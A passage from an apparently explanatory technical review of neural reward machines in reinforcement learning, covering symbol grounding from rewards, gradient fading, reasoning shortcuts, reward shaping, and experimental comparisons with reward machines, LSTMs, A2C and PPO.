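The loss also wastes some information by treating each reward separately. For example, suppose an untrained grounder gives each of the three symbols a probability of one third, and an episode has rewards 0, 0 and +1. The rewards together imply that the third picture shows the door, because the task was unfinished at step 2 and finished at step 3. But the third picture affects only the third reward, and that reward alone is also consistent with the agent finishing at step 2 and then going anywhere. Seven of the 27 possible sequences end in "done", and five of those have the door last, so the label for "door"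 is 5/7 ≈ 0.71 instead of 1. The gap closes as the grounder learns to read the first two pictures and stops giving weight to sequences that finish early.

### Why gradients do not explode, and when they fade

In a recurrent network, the backward pass multiplies the gradient at every step by the derivative of one memory state with respect to the previous one. Over a long sequence, the product can explode or vanish. In *Diffusion of Context and Credit Information in Markovian Models*, Bengio and Frasconi start from an earlier result that gradients vanish in nonlinear recurrent networks that store information reliably. They then analyse models in which the factor at each step is a matrix of transition probabilities, like Aₜ.

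The entries in each row of Aₜ are non-negative and add up to 1, so every entry of Aₜ g(t) is a weighted average of the entries of g(t) and cannot exceed the largest of them in magnitude. Multiplying by these matrices therefore cannot make the gradient explode, however many steps it travels. The local terms can still be very large, since −1/P(t) is huge when the machine assigned the observed reward a probability near zero. But by the soft-label formula, each reward's contribution to the gradient at each softmax input is a difference between two probabilities, which lies between −1 and 1. The chain between steps contains only the matrices Aₜ, so the grounder's weights are not multiplied together from step to step.

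However, averaging pulls the entries of g(t) towards each other, and the grounder learns only from the differences between them. If all machine states had the same entry, no choice of symbol would change the loss. Bengio and Frasconi measure this effect with Dobrushin's coefficient, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two rows of a matrix, maximized over all pairs of rows. It is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if some pair has no state in common. The coefficient of a product of matrices is at most the product of their coefficients, so repeated mixing can shrink these differences exponentially fast. In the running example, the rows of A₂ for "waiting for b" and "done" differ by 0.3 on this measure. The gap between the two states' entries is 1.79 in g(2) and 0.54 in g(1), which is 0.3 times as large.

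Some of this merging is part of the task. A door sends both "waiting for b" and "done" to "done", and later rewards cannot depend on which of the two states the machine was in. The rest comes from the grounder's uncertainty. Suppose 28 pictures of empty cells lie between an early observation and the reward, and the grounder gives each a 10 percent chance of being the door. At every step, a tenth of the probability in "waiting for b" moves to "done", so after 28 steps the gap between the two states shrinks to 0.9²⁸, or about 5 percent, of its original size. With an untrained grounder that gives every symbol a probability of one third, about a hundred-thousandth of the gap is left. If the grounder is certain that the cells are empty, each Aₜ is the identity matrix and the gap does not shrink. The machine can therefore pass credit back across more steps as the grounder improves.

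Bengio and Frasconi also find that, in Markovian models generally, contrast survives best when transition probabilities are close to 0 or 1. When they multiplied random 8-state matrices in which every transition was possible, the rows of the product were almost equal after four steps. When they trained a hidden Markov model of the right size without specifying which transitions could occur, only 1 of 160 runs found a good solution. They advise taking the structure from prior knowledge where possible. An NRM with a given automaton does this, so only the symbol grounding remains uncertain.

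The fading weakens learning most from rewards that the machine already predicts with high probability. Suppose the untrained grounder reads a 30-step episode in which the agent completes the task at the last step. The machine needs only one "pickaxe" and a later "door", so it predicts success by step 30 with a probability above 99.9 percent, and the grounder learns almost nothing from the final +1. But the machine gave the reward of 0 at step 29 a probability of only about 0.00012, and dividing the small gaps in the gradient by that number makes them large again. The probability of the label "empty cell" rises from 0.33 to 0.48 for all 29 pictures. So the grounder first learns from a long episode that most pictures do not advance the task. Even an episode with no reward can train the grounder while the machine wrongly predicts success, and Pannacci and colleagues keep such episodes for training.

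Umili and colleagues' graded rewards reduce the number of steps over which credit must be propagated. If reaching the pickaxe changes the reward at once, the local term at that step already separates "waiting for a" from "waiting for b". The grounder can then learn what the pickaxe looks like without needing the reward for reaching the door.

### Alternating with the policy

The recorded episodes come from an agent that is learning at the same time. In the 2024 experiments, the grounder starts with random weights. During an episode, the machine computes a state distribution at each time step, and the agent uses the observation and that distribution to choose its action. Umili and colleagues call this the reasoning step. The learning step occurs at regular intervals and trains the grounder on the recorded observations and rewards.

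The policy is trained with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard algorithm that learns a policy together with an estimate of future reward, and is updated every 5 steps. The grounder is trained every 120 episodes, for up to 100 passes over its data (epochs). A run lasts 10,000 episodes, so the grounder is trained about 83 times. The policy and the grounder both use Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.0004. The grounder is a network of three fully connected layers when its input is the agent's coordinates. For images, it is a small convolutional network with the same design as the policy's feature extractor, except for the number of outputs and the final softmax.

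The grounder and the policy depend on each other during training. The grounder can learn only about places the agent has visited, and the agent chooses its route partly from a state distribution that is wrong at first, because the grounder is untrained for the first 120 episodes. The grounder stays fixed between training rounds, which gives the policy a stable input to learn from. But each new round can change what a given state distribution means in practice, and a policy that had adapted to the old errors then has to adjust.

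Dewidar and Umili use the same cycle and loss but also learn the automaton. Pannacci and colleagues keep the matrices fixed but draw episodes from many tasks. For the grid world, they train the grounder in batches of 16 from a buffer of 2,048 episodes and keep another 512 for validation.

### Why the policy's loss does not train the grounder

Pannacci and colleagues cannot train their whole system with a single loss, even though the policy depends on the grounder's output. Their agent uses the grounder's most probable symbol to rewrite the LTL formula, and the policy receives an encoding of the rewritten formula. Choosing a single symbol blocks the gradient, just as it does in an ordinary reward machine. They use the NRM only to train the grounder, and the agent doesn't use it when acting.

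The policies of Umili and colleagues and of Dewidar and Umili receive the full state distribution, so gradients from the policy's loss could in principle flow back into the grounder, but both papers describe reward prediction as the grounder's only training signal. Separating the two makes sense because reward prediction has a correct answer at every step, and the automaton ties that answer to the meanings of the symbols. The policy's loss would favour any output that helped the agent choose actions, even if the symbol "door" no longer corresponded to a door. A2C also updates on fragments of 5 steps, which are too short to connect a visit to the pickaxe with a reward that comes much later.

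Neither loss measures how the reward would change if the agent moved differently. The recorded images are constants in the unrolled machine. Gradients flow from the predicted reward back to the grounder's reading of each image but not to the actions that led to it, because the environment that produced the image is not part of the calculation. A2C learns about actions by trying them and raising the probability of those that turned out better than expected.

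### Gradients that reach the actions

If the environment is a differentiable program, backpropagation can continue past the observation. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, train simulated robots in a physics simulator that can compute how a small change in a motor's torque would change the robot's next position and speed. They connect the simulator to a softened automaton, so gradients run from the reward through the automaton and the physics to the actions.

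Their softened automaton updates its state distribution as an NRM does, but it has no grounder to train. A designer defines each proposition as an inequality g(s) > 0 on the simulator's state, for example "the torso's height minus the critical height is above zero". A sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−g(s))), turns the inequality into a probability. The probability is 0.5 at the threshold and goes from near 0 to near 1 over roughly 10 centimetres in their tasks. The probability of a set of propositions is the product of their individual probabilities.

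The tasks use LTL over infinite sequences, so the automaton accepts a run that keeps returning to an accepting state. The agent's reward at each step is proportional to the probability that the automaton is in an accepting state. In the unsoftened version, where the automaton is always in one definite state, the expected return with the right discounting approaches the probability of satisfying the formula as the discount factor approaches 1, so an expected return of 0.9 near that limit means roughly a 90 percent chance of success.

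In a parking example, a car moving at 10 metres per second brakes at a constant rate and must stop in a parking area 10 to 20 metres ahead. Only decelerations between 2.5 and 5 metres per second squared work. Softening replaces the abrupt change in return at each limit with a slope, so a car that brakes slightly too gently gets a gradient towards braking harder. Further from the limits the slope is still tiny, and a noisy estimate of it could point the wrong way. Gradients from the simulator help here because they vary less than estimates from trial and error.

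Bozkurt and colleagues ran experiments on a cart with a pole and on the legged robots Hopper, Cheetah and Ant. The legged robots had to keep their bodies above a critical height, return repeatedly to a safer height, reach a target speed and then stop. The researchers compared two algorithms that use the simulator's gradients, SHAC and AHAC, with two widely used ones that do not, PPO and SAC, over 100 million steps and five random seeds.

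On both the cart and Hopper, SHAC and AHAC passed a return of 0.8 within 20 million steps. No SAC run achieved a meaningful return on the cart in 100 million steps, and one PPO run also failed. On Hopper, PPO needed all 100 million steps to converge. On Cheetah, SHAC and AHAC passed 0.9, while PPO settled on a worse policy and SAC stopped improving.

Two further results suggest that the gradients caused the difference in performance. PPO and SAC did equally well with softened and unsoftened rewards, so a smoother reward is not enough by itself. When SHAC and AHAC trained on unsoftened rewards, they mostly did worse than PPO and SAC, and they learned no reasonable policy on Cheetah and Ant. All four algorithms succeeded on much simpler formulas.

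The method also works with ordinary reward machines. On two Cheetah tasks from Toro Icarte and colleagues, SHAC with softened machines reached returns of about 15,400 and 21,100 after 3 million steps, compared with about 8,300 and 9,100 for the best earlier results. This comparison is weaker evidence because the earlier results used different learning algorithms and their figures come from a graph in the older paper.

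Bozkurt and colleagues also give an upper bound on the difference between softened and unsoftened returns. Their proof assumes that the automaton takes a false transition only when the soft labels for all propositions are wrong. A single wrong proposition is often enough, so the bound is probably too optimistic for formulas with several propositions. If the sigmoid's slope is too shallow, the soft reward no longer matches the formula, and if it is too steep, gradients are very large at the threshold and almost zero elsewhere.

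Differentiating through the physics also reintroduces the exploding gradients that the automaton avoids. The rows of a simulator's derivatives do not add up to 1, and a collision can make them very large. Bozkurt and colleagues say plain BPTT is useful for roughly 100 steps, but their episodes run to 1,024. SHAC therefore cuts each episode into short segments and uses a learned estimate of the reward after each segment ends. AHAC also adjusts segment length based on the robot's contacts with the ground.

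The method needs a differentiable simulator, continuous states and an inequality for every proposition. The image-based grid world of Umili and colleagues has none of these.

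## Which symbol meanings the rewards can identify

Training adjusts the symbol grounder until the machine predicts the observed rewards, so the grounder can learn only those differences between symbols that change some reward. The task determines which differences these are, and they show up sooner or later depending on when the environment gives rewards.

### Paying only at completion

Umili and colleagues illustrate the problem with the task "visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order", where the lava is just another place to reach. Its automaton has eight states, one for each subset of the items. Suppose the agent receives a positive reward in the state where it has visited all three and 0 in the other seven.

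When only completion is rewarded, an agent that never finishes the task receives only zero rewards. A grounder that reads every picture as an empty cell predicts these correctly, so failed episodes provide no training signal for recognizing a pickaxe. A successful episode provides a little information. The picture at the moment of success must show the pickaxe, the lava or the door, since nothing else completes the task, but the reward does not identify which. The other two items must appear earlier. If the agent succeeds at step 30, up to 406 pairs of earlier pictures could show them.

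The 2024 remedy based the reward on the distance from each machine state to the nearest final state. The eight states fall into four reward levels: one state with no items visited, three with one item, three with two, and the final state. Even in an unfinished episode, the step at which the reward rises now shows which picture contains an item. It still doesn't show which item, because the three states on each middle level have the same reward.

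Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco compared the two kinds of reward in a 2026 paper, with ten runs per setting. They used both versions of the grid world and two classes of tasks. In the first class, the agent only has to visit items, in any order or in sequence, while the second class also forbids some items. The useful comparison for grounding is between the NRM and an ordinary reward machine that has the true labelling function, since they differ only in that the NRM has to learn the symbols.

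With graded rewards, the NRM received almost as much reward as the machine with true labels, especially when its inputs were coordinates. With sparse rewards, which were positive for success, negative for irreversible failure and 0 otherwise, both did worse. On the first class, the machine with true labels levelled off at about 70 to 80 points out of 100 and then declined, while the NRM settled lower. Umili and Capobianco attribute the NRM's lower reward to poorly grounded symbols. That is plausible, but the comparison measures reward, not how often the grounder identifies symbols correctly.

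On the second class, both methods converged to a total reward of 0, meaning the agents learned to avoid the forbidden items but not to collect the others. This happened even with perfect labels, so the main cause was exploration, because an agent that acts at random rarely completes the sequence even once. The result still suggests that forbidden items are easier to ground. Stepping on one produces a negative reward at that step, which leaves little doubt about which picture caused it. Dewidar and Umili give the same explanation for their own results, where learning the automaton helped most on tasks with something to avoid.

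### Graded rewards and the best policy

Both papers call the graded scheme potential-based reward shaping. In the strict sense, which goes back to Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999, that means keeping the original reward and adding

F(q, q′) = γΦ(q′) − Φ(q)

whenever the machine moves from q to q′. Here Φ is a number attached to each machine state, called its potential. Over an episode the discounted additions cancel in pairs. If the potential counts as zero when the episode ends, all that remains is −Φ(q₀), which is the same whatever the agent does. Strict shaping therefore leaves the best policy unchanged.

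The two papers instead define a fixed reward for each machine state. A Moore machine could not output F without extra states, because F also depends on the previous state. For example, with γ = 1, the agent should receive a bonus for entering the state "one item visited" but nothing for staying there.

The difference can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent starts at position 0 in a corridor and must visit items at −3, +1 and +4. Going left first, it reaches the items at steps 3, 7 and 10. Going right first, it reaches them at steps 1, 4 and 11. A discounted reward at completion favours going left, which finishes a step sooner. But if the reward at each step is the number of items visited so far and the episode always lasts 20 steps, going right is better, with a total of 47 against 43. If the episode ended at completion instead, the agent would do better to stop after two items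 and collect a reward of 2 per step than to finish for a single reward of 3.

Graded rewards can still train the grounder, and an agent that goes right still completes the task. Strict shaping would also give the grounder a signal when the agent made progress, without changing the best policy, but the machine would have to assign rewards to transitions.

### Reasoning shortcuts and ungroundable symbols

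Even unlimited data may not determine what a symbol means. Umili and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a renaming α: P → P, other than the identity, under which the machine still produces every reward in the data. With such a renaming, the grounder outputs α(p) when the picture shows symbol p. A renaming can swap two symbols or merge them into one.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) surveys the same problem across systems that combine neural networks with logic. In one example, a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses the two still stops at all the right times, so the confusion doesn't lower its accuracy. The confusion can persist even if the training images contain every combination of pedestrians and lights.

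A symbol is ungroundable through a formula if some renaming changes that symbol and leaves the formula logically equivalent to the original. This depends only on the formula, so Umili and colleagues call a shortcut unremovable if it preserves the rewards on every possible sequence of symbols. An agent that has seen only some of these sequences may face more shortcuts, which better exploration can remove.

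### Counting the renamings

With five symbols, a to e, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 renamings, including the correct one. For the task "visit a and b", 54 of them preserve every reward. The sequence a, b completes the task, so its renamed version must too, which means that a and b either stay the same or swap. The other three symbols never change the machine state. Each can become c, d or e, but not a or b, because the machine state would then advance when the agent had made no progress. This gives 3³ = 27 choices for these three symbols, and 2 × 27 = 54 renamings in all.

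The same reasoning gives the counts for all eight tasks in the 2024 experiments. The last column lists the symbols that keep their meaning under every working renaming. All the others are ungroundable.

| Task | Reward-preserving renamings | Symbols identified |
|---|---|---|
| Visit a and b | 2 × 3³ = 54 | none |
| Visit a, b and c | 6 × 2² = 24 | none |
| a then b | 3³ = 27 | a, b |
| a then b, and c at any time | 2² = 4 | a, b, c |
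| Visit a and b, avoid c | 2 × 2² = 8 | c |
| Visit a and b, avoid c and d | 2 × 2² = 8 | e |
| a then b, avoid c | 2² = 4 | a, b, c |
| a then b, avoid c and d | 2² = 4 | a, b, e |

These match the numbers that Umili and colleagues published. Their counts include the correct renaming, which Marconato and colleagues subtract in their counting formula. Without it, "visit a and b" has 53 shortcuts, not 54. The average is about 27 for the four tasks with nothing to avoid and 6 for the other four. Requiring an order reduces the number of shortcuts because it gives a and b different roles. A prohibition also reduces it, by giving a role to a symbol that would otherwise have none.

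The counts would be the same if the environment gave a reward only at completion. For "a then b", the only two-symbol sequence that succeeds is "a, b", so both symbols must keep their meanings. The sequences "c, b" and "a, c" must fail, so c cannot be mapped to a or b. Graded rewards therefore let the grounder find the evidence sooner, but on these tasks, with unlimited data, they would identify no more meanings than a completion reward alone.

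The same symmetry explains why the grounder in the *Visual Reward Machines* experiment confused the gem with the pickaxe. The agent could collect them in either order, so swapping them doesn't change the rewards.

A grounder can read two pictures of the same symbol differently. In "a then b" it could read one empty cell as a gem and another as lava, so there are many more working grounders than working renamings. Still, checking the renamings is enough to tell whether a task has any shortcuts. If a grounder predicts every reward on every possible sequence of pictures, then its readings of any one picture per true symbol must form a working renaming. So if only the correct renaming works, the grounder must read every picture correctly. Marconato and colleagues prove a similar result for a broader class of probabilistic systems.

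### Searching for shortcuts automatically

Longer formulas are harder to analyse by hand. The obvious automatic method is to try every renaming and check whether the renamed formula is logically equivalent to the original, but each check can take time exponential in the formula's length. Testing a renaming on all sequences is impossible, because sequences can be arbitrarily long.

Umili and colleagues instead grow the test sequences one symbol at a time. Their algorithm starts with every renaming as a candidate and tests each one on all the one-symbol sequences. It runs the machine on each sequence and on its renamed version, and discards the candidate if the rewards ever differ. It then extends the surviving candidates' sequences by one symbol and repeats the test. Discarding early is safe because a renaming that fails on a short sequence also fails on every longer sequence that begins with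 it.

Two rules limit the growth:

- **Absorbing states.** A state is absorbing if no symbol leads out of it, like "done" in the running example. If the original and renamed sequences have both reached absorbing states, their rewards can never change again, so the algorithm stops extending that sequence.
- **Repeated states.** If adding a symbol changes neither the state reached by the original sequence nor the state reached by the renamed one, the longer sequence behaves exactly like the shorter one from then on. The algorithm leaves it out.

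When no list grows any further, the remaining candidates are the reward-preserving renamings.

For "a then b" with graded rewards, the first round tests only single symbols. Only a raises the reward, so a must stay a and no other symbol may become a. That leaves 4⁴ = 256 of the 3,125 candidates. In the second round, the sequence a, b requires b to stay b, and sequences such as a, c exclude candidates that turn another symbol into b, which leaves the 27 correct answers. Confirming each of them takes 14 sequences in total, out of the 155 sequences of up to three symbols.

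On average, the search took about 0.6 seconds per task for the first class and 0.2 seconds for the second, compared with about 435 and 400 seconds for the brute-force method. For individual tasks, the search was roughly 650 to 2,400 times faster.

The method has two limits. The number of initial candidates still grows very quickly with the size of the alphabet. Ten symbols have 10¹⁰ renamings, which would take about three weeks even if each candidate took no longer than in the five-symbol tasks. Also, the second rule detects only symbols that leave both states unchanged. This is enough for the eight tasks, whose automata never return to a state they have left. But in a task such as "visit the door an even number of times", each visit flips the state, and the sequences would grow forever. Remembering every pair of states already reached would solve this, since a machine with |Q| states has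 at most |Q|² such pairs.

### Which shortcuts do harm

In "visit a and b", a grounder that swaps the two symbols also swaps two machine states. When the agent has visited only the pickaxe, the machine is in the state for having visited only the door. The policy can use the swapped states just as well, because it learns by trial and error what to do in each state, regardless of the state's name. Merging c with d doesn't affect the machine state at all, because neither symbol ever changes it.

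The same holds for every unremovable shortcut, as long as the agent performs only the task it trained on. If two histories lead the renamed machine to the same state, it produces the same rewards after both for any continuation. Because the renaming preserves rewards, the true rewards must also be the same. The reported state therefore still contains everything about the past that affects future rewards, which is all the policy needs from it. Problems could arise if later training moved the grounder from one renaming to another, because the states the policy had learned to use would then be swapped.

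Shortcuts that persist only because data are missing can harm even the original task. If the agent has never gone from the pickaxe to the door, the grounder may classify the door as an empty cell and still make no wrong predictions. The machine would then fail to register the agent's first success. But the reward for that success contradicts the classification, so the next round of training can correct it.

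The unremovable shortcuts cause errors when the grounder is reused for a different task. For example, suppose the grounder that swaps a and b is used for the new task "a then b". If the agent goes to the pickaxe and then the door, the grounder labels the visits "door, pickaxe", and the machine marks the task as unfinished. If the agent goes in the wrong order, the machine marks the task as complete. Merged symbols can cause worse errors. A grounder that learned from "a then b" may label lava as a gem, so an agent that relied on it for "a then b, avoid lava" would get no warning before stepping into the lava.

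Marconato and colleagues describe a similar failure with the car that confuses pedestrians and red lights. If an autonomous ambulance reused the car's network with a rule that permits crossing red lights in an emergency, it would then drive on when there were pedestrians in the road. The confusion also makes explanations misleading, because the stated reason for stopping for a pedestrian would be a red light.

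### Remedies

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the prior knowledge (here the automaton), the coverage of the training data, the range of functions the network can represent, and the loss. Changing any of these can reduce the number of shortcuts.

The NRM applies the same grounder to each picture separately, which limits the possible renamings. Marconato and colleagues show this effect in a task where a system sees two bits and learns only whether they differ. There are 15 shortcuts if the network reads both bits together, but only one if the same network reads each bit separately, and that one flips both bits. The reduction is far larger for "a then b" when sequences have two pictures and only success is rewarded. A network that read both pictures together could map each of the 24 unsuccessful symbol pairs to any of the 24, giving 24²⁴ (about 10³³) possible renamings, while a grounder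 that reads each picture separately allows 27.

Changing the knowledge can also reduce the number of working renamings. Adding "avoid c" to "visit a and b" cuts it from 54 to 8, provided that the environment penalises c. A designer could instead keep the original task and give a larger reward for reaching the pickaxe first than for reaching the door first. This would rule out swapping the two symbols and leave 27 renamings, but it would give the agent a reason to prefer one order. No choice of rewards for the machine states can separate c, d and e in the original task, because these symbols never change the state.

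Labelled examples, which the survey calls concept supervision, can identify the meaning of any symbol. In "visit a and b", adding labels for a, c, d and e in turn would reduce the 54 renamings to 27, 9, 3 and 1. One label per symbol is enough only if the grounder generalises from the labelled picture to every other picture of that symbol, and pictures of empty cells may look quite different from one another.

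The survey also lists methods that need no labels, including reconstruction, contrastive learning and entropy maximisation. Reconstruction trains a network to rebuild the input from what it extracted, and contrastive learning trains it to give similar inputs similar representations. Both can discourage a grounder from merging gems with lava, which look different. Entropy maximisation can do so by encouraging the grounder to use all its symbols, although equal use would be the wrong target in a grid that is mostly empty. But even if such methods ruled out every merger, "visit a and b" would keep 2 × 3! = 12 renamings, because a grounder can learn from images that two items differ, but not which of them the formula calls a.

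Where shortcuts remain, a system can at least signal which concepts they affect. One approach in the survey is to train an ensemble of networks and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. In an NRM, averaging the networks' symbol probabilities can distort the reward prediction. Suppose one grounder is correct and another swaps a and b. With either grounder, the machine predicts success with certainty once the agent has visited both. Averaging the grounders' symbol probabilities gives 50 percent a and 50 percent b for each picture. The machine treats the two readings as independent, so it predicts success with a probability of only 0.5. Averaging the reward predictions of two complete machines avoids this error, and comparing their symbols still reveals the disagreement.

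Marconato and colleagues consider finding effective remedies that need little annotation an open problem. When several tasks share a grounder, their formulas can replace some labels. For example, "a then b" alone allows 27 renamings, but adding "c then d" leaves only the correct one. Pannacci and colleagues find that training on many tasks at once gives the grounder enough signal even with sparse rewards.

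## Feeding the machine state to the policy, and the gain over recurrent networks

The grounder and the automaton together estimate the agent's progress on its task. The policy has to combine that estimate with the current observation, and researchers have tried several ways to do this.

### Ways to condition the policy

If the machine state is certain, the simplest way to give it to the policy is to append it to the observation as a one-hot vector. In the running example, if the agent observes its two coordinates, the policy would receive five numbers, such as (x, y, 0, 1, 0) once the agent has the pickaxe. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this as their baseline, because any standard learning algorithm can work with the longer input.

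An NRM puts the state distribution in the same positions. When the observation is an image, a convolutional network reduces it to a list of features, and Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco append the distribution to that list. The feature network is separate from the grounder and is trained with the policy, so the policy still receives features of the image when the grounder's output is wrong.

A designer could instead give the policy only the most probable machine state. Suppose the state distribution is (0.4, 0.6, 0). The most probable state is "waiting for b", so the policy would send the agent to the door, and 40 percent of the time the agent would arrive without the pickaxe. A policy that receives the whole distribution can learn to send the agent back over the pickaxe cell first if it is close by. Pannacci and colleagues select a single symbol before updating the task state, so if the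 grounder assigns the wrong symbol to one picture, the policy may work from the wrong formula for the rest of the episode.

Another option is to learn a separate value function Q(s, a) for each machine state, which estimates the future reward from taking action a in environment state s. Toro Icarte and colleagues compared this design with a single network that takes the machine state as an input. In their test world, the agent has to touch coloured balls in a given order as they bounce around a box. Separate networks with six layers of 64 units did about as well as one network with three layers of 1,024 units. Training one separate network doesn't affect the others, but each has to learn how the agent moves. Separate networks are also less suited to an uncertain machine state, because no single network is then the right one to use.

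Toro Icarte and colleagues also divided the task further, with one policy for each transition of the automaton and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. The agent learned quickly but often settled on a worse solution, because each policy learns to complete its own transition as soon as possible. For example, an agent sent for coffee goes to the nearest machine even if another one is on the way to the office.

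### Counterfactual experience

Knowing the automaton lets an agent learn more from each step. Suppose the agent in the running example reaches the door before it has the pickaxe. The machine stays in state 0 and the reward is 0. From that outcome alone, the agent can learn only that the door is useless at this stage. But the agent can also work out from the automaton that the same step in state 1 would have moved the machine to state 2 and given a reward of +1. By storing this version too, the agent can learn how to reach the door before it needs to.

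Formally, after a move from s to s′ under action a, the method creates one experience for every machine state q:

(s, q, a, λ(q′), s′, q′), where q′ = δ(q, L(s′)).

The copies are valid because the probability of reaching s′ from s under a does not depend on the machine state, so each copy has the correct probability of occurring. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this fact to prove that tabular Q-learning, which keeps one value per state and action, still converges to an optimal policy when it learns from the copies.

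The gain can be large. In one of their tasks, a simulated cheetah-like robot earns a reward each time it completes a lap between two points. With counterfactual experience, it averaged nine laps per episode by the end of training, compared with about six for the method with one policy per transition. The same learning algorithm without either technique did no better than chance after 30 million steps, which took more than three days.

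However, the copies help only if the agent sometimes does by accident what a later stage requires. In a second task, the robot had to pass five points in a row and earned the large reward only at the last. It couldn't reach the last point without passing the others, so the copies contained little new information. They improved some runs, but not reliably. The method also takes more computation, because the number of updates grows with the number of machine states.

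It needs a known automaton, a correct labelling function and an off-policy learning algorithm, one that can learn from actions chosen by a different policy. A2C is on-policy, so it adjusts the policy using actions the policy has just chosen, and the policy might have chosen differently in another machine state.

An NRM that is still learning lacks the correct labelling function, and the rewards in the copies come from the machine rather than the environment. If the grounder labels an empty cell as the door, every visit to that cell creates a copy in which stepping there from state 1 earns +1. With eight machine states, seven of every eight experiences would depend on the grounder. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco warn that such copies may harm learning unless the grounding is guaranteed correct, and they leave combining them with NRMs to future work.

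### Why the policy's input shifts

Even without the copies, the policy has to learn from an input whose meaning changes. Suppose an untrained grounder gives pickaxe, door and empty cell a probability of one third each, whatever the picture shows. After ten steps the state distribution is about (0.017, 0.087, 0.896) wherever the agent has been, so the input depends only on the number of steps taken. Once the grounder can classify the pictures, the same distribution means that the agent has probably visited the pickaxe and then the door. A policy that learned to treat a high third entry as "late in the episode" then has to unlearn that.

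An on-policy algorithm copes with this fairly well because it uses each experience immediately and then discards it, so the state distributions in its data always come from the current grounder. An off-policy algorithm usually samples old experiences at random from a replay buffer. As Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco point out, a stored state distribution comes from the grounder at the time of storage, which may differ a lot from the current one. One could store whole episodes and run the current machine over them at each draw, but this would mean processing every episode from its beginning.

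### The 2024 comparison

Umili and colleagues tested whether the machine state helps by training agents on the eight tasks from the previous section, four with forbidden items and four without, in both the coordinate and image versions of the grid world. They used graded rewards, scaled so that the best possible total was 100.

They compared the NRM with an ordinary reward machine and with an LSTM, a widely used recurrent network whose gates control what its memory keeps and forgets. All three used A2C with the same settings and the same policy network of three layers with 120 units. They differed in what they were told:

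| Method | Rewards | Automaton | True symbols | What carries the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | yes | no | no | Two learned memory layers of 50 units |
| NRM | yes | yes | no | State distribution |
| Reward machine | yes | yes | yes | Exact machine state |

Each method had five runs on each version of each task, for a total of 240 runs of 10,000 episodes each. The NRM's learning curves lie between those of the reward machine and the LSTM, and much closer to the reward machine's. With coordinates, the NRM ends at almost the same reward as the reward machine. With images, it falls somewhat further behind. The LSTM does much worse and often settles early on a mediocre policy, especially in tasks with something to avoid. Umili and colleagues published curves averaged over each class, without a table of final scores, so the exact size of the gaps is hard to state.

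The advantage over the LSTM depends on the graded rewards. When Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco repeated the comparison in 2026 with rewards only for final success or failure, all three methods got worse and the NRM was only slightly better than the LSTM.

Neural reward machines perform nearly as well as the reward machine, which is good evidence that the grounder learned enough for these tasks. Their gain over the LSTM is harder to interpret because, as Umili and colleagues acknowledge, the methods assume different knowledge. The LSTM has to discover from rewards alone that the task has stages.

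The NRM also gets more training from the same data, because its grounder trains on the recorded episodes many times, while A2C trains the LSTM on each short fragment once. The experiments did not include an LSTM that also learned to predict rewards from the recorded episodes, which would have shown how much of the gap comes from this extra training and how much from the automaton.

### One picture per symbol

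The items in the 2024 grid never moved, so the image changed only with the agent's position and was always the same for a given cell. Pannacci and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, note that a fixed layout makes learning the symbols as trivial as recognising one image per symbol.

A grounder trained this way could learn to output the symbol "pickaxe" whenever the agent is in the top left corner, without learning what a pickaxe looks like. It would then fail if the pickaxe were moved. The image version is therefore closer to the coordinate version than it seems, because in both the grounder has to learn which locations correspond to which symbols. The fixed layout also makes the task easier for the policy, since the door is always in the same place.

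The comparison on the 2024 grid is still fair because all three methods had the same advantage, but the experiment provides little evidence about perception. Pannacci and colleagues placed the items at random in every episode, on a larger grid, and their grounder still learned the symbols. But they trained on thousands of tasks instead of one, used PPO instead of A2C, and did not compare with an LSTM like the one from 2024. The evidence for a single-task advantage over a recurrent network therefore comes from fixed layouts.

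### Did A2C train the LSTM well?

The LSTM's poor results could reflect a limit of recurrent networks or a weakness in how A2C trains them. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) studied how well reward alone teaches a recurrent network the state of a hidden automaton.

Each episode is a string of symbols that moves the automaton from state to state. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether it controls the current step, and how much time is left, but not the automaton's state. It receives a reward of 1 at the end if the final state is accepting, and 0 otherwise. Since the symbols are given, the experiment isolates the problem of remembering from that of perception.

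Because Allchin knows the automaton, he can compute the best achievable success rate by working backwards from the last step. Let V(q, r) be the best chance of success from state q with r steps left, and c the probability that the agent controls a step. V(q, 0) is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the others. For r > 0,

V(q, r) = c · maxₐ V(δ(q, a), r−1) + (1−c) · meanₐ V(δ(q, a), r−1).

He then divides the agent's success rate by this optimum, so a score of 1 is perfect.

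In the parity task, for example, the agent must end with an even number of 1s. If it controls the last step and knows the current parity, it can always succeed, but if the environment controls the last step, it succeeds with probability 0.5. The optimal success rate is therefore 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75. Random play succeeds half the time, so its score relative to the optimum is 0.5/0.75 ≈ 0.67.

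Allchin also tests whether the network has learned the automaton's state. He trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to read the true state from the network's internal features. The "probe gap" is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. To check that the network can represent the state, he trains the same kind of recurrent network, a GRU, to predict it from correct labels. This GRU reaches an accuracy of 1.00, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. A low probe gap after reinforcement learning therefore means that the network failed to learn the state, even though it could have represented it.

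He compared A2C with PPO, which reuses each batch of experience several times and limits how far each update can change the policy. His version of PPO also had a more refined estimate of how much each action contributed. He fixed the hypotheses and the decision rule before seeing any PPO results. The second task, "divisible by 3", asks the agent to make the symbols spell a binary number that is a multiple of 3. These are the results when every step gets full credit for the final reward, averaged over five seeds:

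| | Parity: score | Parity: probe gap | Divisible by 3: score | Divisible by 3: probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C | 0.66 | +0.01 | 0.51 | +0.02 |
| PPO | 0.79 | +0.13 | 0.96 | +0.34 |

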